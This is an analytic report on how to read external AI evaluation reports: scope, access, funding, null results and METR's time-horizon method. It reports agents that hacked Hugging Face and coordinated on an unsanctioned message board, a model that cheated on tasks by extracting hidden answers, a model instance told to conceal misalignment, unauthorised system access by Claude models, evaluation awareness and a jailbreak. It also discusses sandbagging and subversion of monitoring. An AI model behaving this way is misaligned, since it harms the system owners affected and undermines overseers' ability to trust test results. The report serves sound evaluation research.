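# What External AI Evaluations Show: Limits of Scope and How the Reports Are Read

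## What an external evaluation report is and what its scope consists of

An external evaluation is a test of an AI system, or a review of a company's claims about the system's safety, by an organisation outside that company. The results usually appear in a report on the evaluator's website, in the developer's system card (the document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards), or both. The practice is recent. The oldest evaluation report on the public list kept by METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is from March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Claude.

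Outside testing exists largely because developers keep so much confidential. Some safety information is commercially sensitive and some would help attackers, so the public cannot check a company's statements directly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, and that independent experts with access to non-public information could do the checking. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or its developer, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for work that involves either or both. In everyday usage, "external evaluation" commonly covers all three.

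The scope of an external evaluation report consists of the systems and risks it covers, the access the evaluator had, the time and computing power available, the choice of attacks, and the terms of publication. A result holds within that scope, and showing that it holds outside requires separate evidence.

### Who evaluates, who pays and who grants access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. Its funding comes from donors, including the UK AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator, and in small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Companies do give it free tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that customers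 normally pay for. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in a single investigation in August 2026.

Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It has venture investors, some philanthropic support, and a product arm that sells or plans to sell monitoring tools for AI agents, first to companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Those companies could well include developers whose models Apollo tests.

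SecureBio tests AI models for knowledge of dangerous biology and checks how well their safeguards hold. The developer typically pays for the evaluation, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. The OpenAI Foundation has also granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's separate outbreak-detection division. While that grant was pending, SecureBio's evaluation team published an assessment that faulted GPT-5.5's safeguards. This is some evidence that the funding did not keep SecureBio from publishing criticism, though it would be harder to detect if its assessments gradually became more lenient.

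The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, complete the group. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by these two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. The letter would bar AI companies from owning or governing their evaluators, and bar evaluators from having other significant business with those companies or accepting payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators could still charge an ordinary fee, but a large contract for monitoring software might count as other significant business.

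The developer grants access to the model, regardless of who pays for the evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, it does so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR labels twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports on its list as partnerships with a developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model if the developer keeps its weights private. That consent can be specific. For example, the Future of Life Institute's safety index (2025) recorded that UK AISI had received an early snapshot of one developer's model, and Apollo a pre-release snapshot, in both cases to study misalignment.

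### Five kinds of work

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model work, including refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on biology prompts. The set includes 149 prompts on dual-use research, which models should refuse for the general public, and 144 on harmless neighbouring biology, which they should always answer. A model that refused everything would therefore fail the second group. Safeguard tests can also target a company's internal defences. METR's *Updates* record that in October 2026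 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator reviewing a risk report judges whether the evidence in the company's written case supports its conclusions, and does not have to run its own tests. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026, three of which covered a single section of a longer document.

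Embedded assessments are newer. The evaluators work inside the company, sometimes with access close to an employee's, and study training, internal tests and internal use as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The amount of work varies considerably. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on one set of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

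Incident investigations reconstruct past events. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

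Some outside work fits none of these descriptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies also bring in third parties for specialist knowledge or for extra staff during busy periods of testing, and that such work is less about evaluating safety claims. A statement that "external experts tested the model" could refer to this kind of work.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims a test can support into three groups: a model can do something, a safeguard resists something, or one model outperforms another. Each kind of claim needs its own set-up, and a set-up that suits one will usually spoil the evidence for the others.

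To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. Much of that effort goes into the harness: the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a task. Safeguards interfere with this measurement because a model that refuses a question scores as if it did not know the answer. For this reason, the biological content filter was off when SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model outscored the human experts on all of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. These results are strong evidence about what GPT-5.5 knows, but they provide no evidence about what a member of the public could get out of the released product with the filter on.

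Conversely, if a model refuses 300 dangerous requests, the result shows only that its refusals held on those requests, not whether it could have answered them. An ability that the safeguard test didn't measure may be exposed if someone gets around the refusals or a later version has weaker ones.

To compare models, an evaluator must keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or the same small set of harnesses, for every model. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as a good example. But a shared harness may lack something a particular model needs. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant parts of a long interaction. Testing every model without compaction could give a fair ranking and still understate what GPT-5.5 can do. A ranking also doesn't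 measure absolute capability, so the models in it could all be harmless or all be dangerous.

OpenAI acknowledges that the scheme does not settle how to test propensities, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. Most of Apollo's work concerns propensities. None of the three claims is a claim about risk. NTI (2026), a security nonprofit that convenes a working group of biological evaluators with the AI safety company Concordia AI, says that biological evaluations may support conclusions about capability, safeguards or the help a model gives to people, but that none of them directly measures biological risk. Inferring risk from a capability requires further premises about who would use it, what else they would need, and what would stop them.

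### The form of a limited claim

A properly limited claim has the form "system S, under conditions C, against threat T, with budget B, on date D, showed result R." S is the exact version of the model. C includes the harness, the safeguards switched on, the evaluator's access and the scoring rules. T is the threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. B is the time, attempts, tokens and money allowed.

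These terms can matter more than the headline number. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating as failure, its standard practice, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. With the same model and data, changing one scoring rule, which is part of C, changed R by a factor of more than twenty. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, so that conclusion has a different scope from the test.

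The date of an evaluation matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, the surrounding software or its safeguards. The date is also easy to overlook. OpenAI recommends that reports on agentic systems state the claim, the content of the evaluation, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity, but it does not list the date.

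Some reports limit their claims to specific threats. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement "for these threat models", which were automated AI research and rogue replication (an AI copying itself and running beyond human control). METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

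An invented example shows what happens when somebody shortens such a sentence. An evaluator writes, "Between 9 and 13 March 2026, two testers made 300 attempts to get working ransomware from the 3 March release candidate of Heron 2, using the public interface with the model's refusal training and input filter in place and acting as a lone attacker with no security training who rewords requests in English, and no attempt produced a working program." The company then announces that Heron 2 was "independently tested and found safe".

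| Term | Full sentence | What a reader may take the short version to mean |
|---|---|---|
| S, system | The 3 March release candidate | Heron 2 in every version, including later updates |
| C, conditions | Public interface, refusal training and input filter on | Any route to the model, with any safeguards |
| T, threat | A lone untrained attacker, ransomware, English | Any attacker and any kind of harm |
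| B, budget | Two testers, 300 attempts | As much effort as a real attacker would make |
| D, date | 9 to 13 March 2026 | Today |
| R, result | No working program | Safe |

The change to R is the most misleading because it alters the kind of claim as well as its breadth. The evaluator found that a safeguard held against certain requests, but "safe" describes the model itself. A reader could easily conclude that Heron 2 cannot write ransomware, which nobody tested. The shortened version also keeps the word "independently" but omits who paid, who granted access and who could veto the text, which readers need to know to understand what the word means here.

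### Findings and null results

A null result means that a test looked for a dangerous ability or a weakness and did not find it. It is much weaker evidence than a finding, because one real success proves that something is possible, however narrow the test. For example, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew out forbidden cyber content across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the pattern also worked in long agentic sessions. If the experts had found no jailbreak, that result would have covered only the attacks they tried.

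Probability makes the difference plain. Let $p$ be the chance, before the test, that a weakness exists, and $d$ the chance that the search would find it if it does. After a null result the chance that the weakness exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If a weakness is as likely as not to exist, a search that had a 90% chance of finding it but found nothing lowers the probability to about 9%, while one with a 30% chance lowers it only to 41%. A confirmed success raises it to 100% whatever $d$ was. Null results are therefore useful, but how useful depends on $d$, which in turn depends on the scope. Better access, more time and stronger attacks all raise $d$. In the Heron case, if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, all 300 would still fail about 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

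A model that suspects it is being tested makes $d$ harder to estimate, because its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. It did not. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition.

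Findings also need checking. A success counts only if the model did what the task was meant to measure, and much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent success came from cheating. Even a genuine success shows only that the outcome is possible, not how often it would happen or what resources an attacker would need.

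## What is left out: systems, risks and test runs

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only once, in its final form and shortly before release. A report on such a test does not cover earlier versions that the company's staff used, later updates, other products that contain the same model, or risks that the evaluators did not study. The evaluators may also have excluded some of their test runs, and that choice alone can change the headline figure a great deal.

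### Versions of the system

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Finally, it points to evaluation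 awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

A test of the final version cannot prevent an incident that has already happened, but it can still "catch" the incident in the sense of finding the trait that caused it, if the model still has that trait. In June 2026 METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and still saw frequent cheating, as well as a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of its models, including attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An evaluator who tests only the final version can therefore still receive evidence from earlier in development, if the company noticed the incidents and chose to share them.

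For some questions, the final version is the right one to test. Developers may not finish the filters and account controls around a product until just before release, so a test of an early version can't show whether the public could get past them. The final version is also the right one to test for misuse by customers, because they will only use the released model.

Testing only the final version of a model is weakest where later training has hidden a trait without removing it. Suppose an early version tries to switch off its monitoring, the staff notice, and the company trains the behaviour away. If a test of the final version then finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the training worked, because the test may well find nothing even if the model only learned to be less obvious. An evaluator who knew the history would at least know where to look harder. METR has the same worry about future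 models that misbehave less visibly. It considers the matter impossible to settle through traditional pre-release testing, because settling it would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

Apollo concludes that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The timing of tests does not by itself justify embedding, because an outside evaluator could test earlier versions. UK AISI describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as whenever a model in training exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The stronger argument for embedding is that evaluators cannot observe a company's procedures by testing any version of its model. Apollo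 had a stake in its conclusion because it was becoming an embedded evaluator, though it credits earlier writers, including METR, with the case against relying on final-version tests.

A report can also go out of date after a model is released. UK AISI lists changes that could justify a new test: a significant model update, a new tool such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model themselves. It also includes developments outside the company, because new third-party agent software may let users get more out of a model that the developer hasn't changed.

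Evaluators can try to cover future models by extrapolating from current ones. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it focused mainly on the risks from further development, since automated AI research and rogue replication could both become dangerous before a model's public release. Its conclusion covered the next six months, provided that progress stayed on trend. Covering future models makes the report more useful, but its conclusion then depends on how fast the trend is. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling every six months would bring it to 5.4 hours by the end of the period, while doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 8.6 hours. The conclusion would not cover a model far above either figure, or a company that changed its methods enough to break the trend.

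### Risks outside the threat model

Evaluators state in several ways which risks they left out. The plainest is to name what they did not study. In the Codex-Max report, METR wrote, "We did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max", and went on to exclude other risks. It also limited its conclusion to the threat models it had studied, so a reader who sees only the conclusion quoted still sees the limit. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR instead stated that its testing had focused on capabilities "rather than alignment". This is easier to misread, because a reader could suppose that METR had tested alignment a little and found nothing alarming, when in fact it had noticed some bad behaviour while testing something else.

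METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol also covered only one kind of risk. METR judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. That judgement provides no assurance about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Abilities in different fields tend to rise together, so a result in one field is a weak clue about the others. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that follow-up work on other domains found similar rates of growth at quite different absolute levels. A model could therefore be below a danger threshold in software research and above one in biology.

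An evaluation that leaves out alignment does not test what the model is inclined to do. Evaluators can test ability by asking for the behaviour directly. To test inclination, they must give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave, perhaps with some incentive, without asking it to do so, and record how often it takes the opportunity. This rate applies only to situations like those in the test.

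A low rate is hard to measure and may still matter. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in one session out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 independent sessions would find no attempts about 90% of the time. A company that ran a million similar sessions a day would have about 100 attempts a day. Finding no attempts in 1,000 test sessions is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

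These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls this a crucial assumption of all evaluation, but one that may fail for advanced systems, which could behave differently because an evaluation exists. The paper reproduces an example from Apollo in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. Running more sessions of the same kind would not fix this, because the error comes from the kind of session.

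In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company narrowed the question to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that its own developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims with confidence:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) suggest that the model has no propensity for it
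- the model never attempted it during internal deployment
- developers would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred

Outside evaluators who test a finished model are mainly checking the claim about propensity. To check the claim about training, they would need evidence from the training process, and to check the claim about internal deployment, they would need the company's records. If they found no propensity for subversion, the other two claims would still be unresolved.

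METR concentrated on ability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. If a model could not carry out a takeover, its inclination to attempt one matters less. This is a sound way to judge risk without measuring inclination, but only while models lack the ability. METR expects alignment to become increasingly important as capabilities improve. Leaving out inclination therefore becomes a more serious omission as models get stronger, and a reader of several reports in a row should check whether the later ones still depend on inability.

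METR did draw one conclusion about alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents of its own, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. The inference is somewhat persuasive, particularly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. However, frequent and clumsy cheating is much easier to notice than a rare and careful attempt at subversion, so detecting the cheating is only modest evidence that OpenAI would detect subversion. METR also said that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. On this view, a future report of few problems would be ambiguous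 unless the evaluator had some other way to check the monitoring.

### Excluded runs and GPT-5.6 Sol

The GPT-5.6 Sol report is the clearest case in which the treatment of test runs decided the result. To see why, it helps to know how METR calculates a time horizon. It takes over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. For most tasks it pays people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six independent runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. In its simplest form the curve is

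$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct harness, a basic set-up in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR then scored the same data in three ways.

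| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied chance that the model would have solved the task honestly on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The same as on its other runs of the task |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 100% |

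A hypothetical task shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose that a task takes a person 20 hours, and that in six runs the model solves it honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. The success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 2 if the evaluator discards those runs, and 5 in 6 if cheating counts as success. With $b=1$ and no other evidence, the curve would give time horizons of 4, 20 and 100 hours, respectively.

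More generally, suppose that a model has $s$ honest successes, $f$ honest failures and $c$ cheating runs on a task, and let $q$ be the chance that a cheating run would have succeeded if the model had worked honestly. The success rate that the evaluator wants is

$$r=\frac{s+qc}{s+f+c}.$$

Counting cheating as failure sets $q$ to 0, and counting it as success sets $q$ to 1. Discarding the runs also assumes a value, $q=s/(s+f)$, which is the success rate on the honest runs. That value is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, but it could be about right if the model takes any shortcut it finds, on easy and hard tasks alike. An evaluator cannot work out $q$ from these runs, because nobody saw what the model would have done without the shortcut. They could learn more by closing the loopholes or rewording the instructions, then running the tasks again. METR believes that its prompts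 and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

Discarding runs also destroys information. If the model cheats on all six runs of a task, both $s$ and $f$ are zero and the task drops out. This happened to METR on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. So little data remained on where the model starts to fail that the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

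Each of the three estimates has a weakness. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable measurements. The 71-hour figure depends on the gaps left by the discarded runs. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual method and has the narrowest interval, so readers are most likely to repeat it. But its interval of 5 to 40 hours does not include the uncertainty about how to treat cheating, which is why the other two estimates fall outside it. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having found the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any missed cheating counts as a success and raises the estimate.

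Whether to exclude a run also depends on the risk being assessed. A model that steals the answer to a programming task has not shown that it could do the research the task represents, so METR's standard method makes sense when assessing automated AI research. But the same run might be among the most relevant evidence in the test when assessing whether a model could break out of a restricted environment.

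METR instead based its conclusion about risk on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It inferred from them that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. This rules out the model fully automating AI research only if the best existing models could not do so either, and METR did not state that assumption.

The scores and the trend are reasonable evidence for a conclusion with a wide margin, and full automation is a very high bar, but they would not be enough if the margin were narrow. OpenAI chose which scores to share, and the trend predicts a new model's level but cannot show whether that model is an exception. METR's own test was the evidence most likely to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was a sudden jump, but under one scoring rule the result was higher than METR could measure.

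### When models outgrow the tasks

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol unusually hard to measure, but METR's tasks were already becoming too easy. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting value of $h$ would be infinite, because there would be no failures to limit the estimate. Long before that point, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that limit, and the interval around the lowest one extends well past it.

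The intervals had been widening for months. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end was a little under five times the lower end. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a ratio of about eleven. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate literally. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval under the standard method is somewhat narrower, with a ratio of eight, but only because it leaves out the uncertainty about cheating.

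Earlier in June 2026, METR had met the same limit with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not do so. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, this judgment depended on the trend and on information from the developer, in this case a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

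Such cases also affect the public chart of time horizons. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR considers the number reliable. This is sensible, but a model that METR can't measure reliably may never appear on the chart, and the most capable models are the most likely to be hard to measure. METR also attributes gaps to its limited capacity, and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the recent models without an estimate before the November update.

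METR published that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November. It covered public models and, according to its full title, these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cited reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate would mean a tenfold increase in a year. By Cotra's account, horizons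 doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the old limit of 16, so the longer tasks have extended the range of the measurement, but the main source of error is still the human time for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November, recalculated the horizons by treating human times as uncertain instead of using METR's averages as exact, which made the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only successful attempts makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

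The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every variation, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, ErnestScribbler says the doubling time itself could change if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

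The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The relationship was close to a straight line outside that range, which is somewhat reassuring about the recent figures. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots for checking whether the measure is still valid, especially as test sets grow to include longer tasks.

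Making tasks longer does not bring in work that software cannot score. METR's original tasks were self-contained and had clear criteria for success, so software could score them. METR had already found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores based on human judgement depend on who gives them, and they are harder to put on a common scale than automatic ones. Still, choosing what to test and which result to believe is a large part of research, so a week-long horizon on tasks that software can score does not show that a model could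 do a researcher's work for a week.

Some critics think that the gap between the chart and ordinary work is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. The horizons on the METR scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam estimated those horizons from models' scores on a separate index of benchmarks rather than using METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks were much messier than METR's. The ratios are therefore poor evidence that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks, but better evidence against applying its figures to other kinds of work. METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

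## What the evaluator can see

An evaluator's access determines which explanations of a result they can rule out. If a model fails to write working malware, it may lack the ability, its refusal training may have stopped it, or it may have failed on purpose. The company may also have a stronger version that no outsider has tested. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers often can't tell which of these explanations is right.

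### Levels of access

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its outputs but can't examine its inner workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out that black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), and that evaluators with little technical information struggled to check what a company reported about its model.

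*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access. Querying a model gives evidence about the system itself instead of a description of it, the same test works on any model regardless of its internals, and the company takes fewer risks than with deeper access. The paper also says black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise tests. The two papers' main claims are compatible, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient.

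There was still no common vocabulary for degrees of access, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) proposes one. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time to do the work. Access to the model can be black-box; grey-box, which adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals; or white-box, which adds full access to the internals and the ability to change them. The paper combines these into three overall levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

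| What the evaluator gets | A question it helps to answer | Place in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What does the product do when someone asks? | Black-box |
| A version with refusals removed | Does the model lack the ability, or does it only decline to use it? | Black-box |
| Chain of thought | Did the model try its best, and did it suspect a test? | Black-box |
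| Fine-tuning | Would a little training bring out an ability that prompts did not? | Grey-box |
| Model internals | Does the model register something that it does not write down? | Grey-box to observe, white-box to change |
| Company records and staff | What happened during training and internal use? | Model information |

Black-box access is a broad category in this scheme. One evaluator might have the public product a few days early, while another has the raw chain of thought, several versions from the middle of training, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. Both have black-box access, but only the second could say much about the upper limit of what the model can do, so a reader needs to know what the access included.

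Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. They help to measure rare behaviour. The probability that a model answers a prompt $x$ with a particular text $y$ of $n$ tokens is

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The evaluator can therefore calculate how likely a rare forbidden answer is without waiting for it to turn up in a sample. But the calculation gives the probability of only one exact wording, and if the model reasons before it answers, the evaluator has to average over many possible chains of thought. The method works best for short answers, such as a choice between options.

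Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of hard questions correctly, then 70% of a fresh set after training on 50 examples. Fifty examples could hardly have taught it the subject, so it probably had most of the ability already. If the score stays at 10%, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than prompting alone could provide, however clever the prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that fine-tuning is especially valuable for evaluating models that customers can modify, because an attacker could fine-tune them too.

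White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, lets an evaluator look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that goes with a concept such as lying. They can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks of this kind can uncover dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that testing by prompts misses. Probes make mistakes, though, because a probe learns whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind.

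An evaluator needs records to find out what an earlier version of a model did, because tests cannot reveal it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a clear example. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Although METR did not find the fourth incident, Anthropic found it because it was preparing records for METR. A list of METR's findings would not show this benefit of giving an outside evaluator access.

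### Evaluation awareness in GPT-5.5

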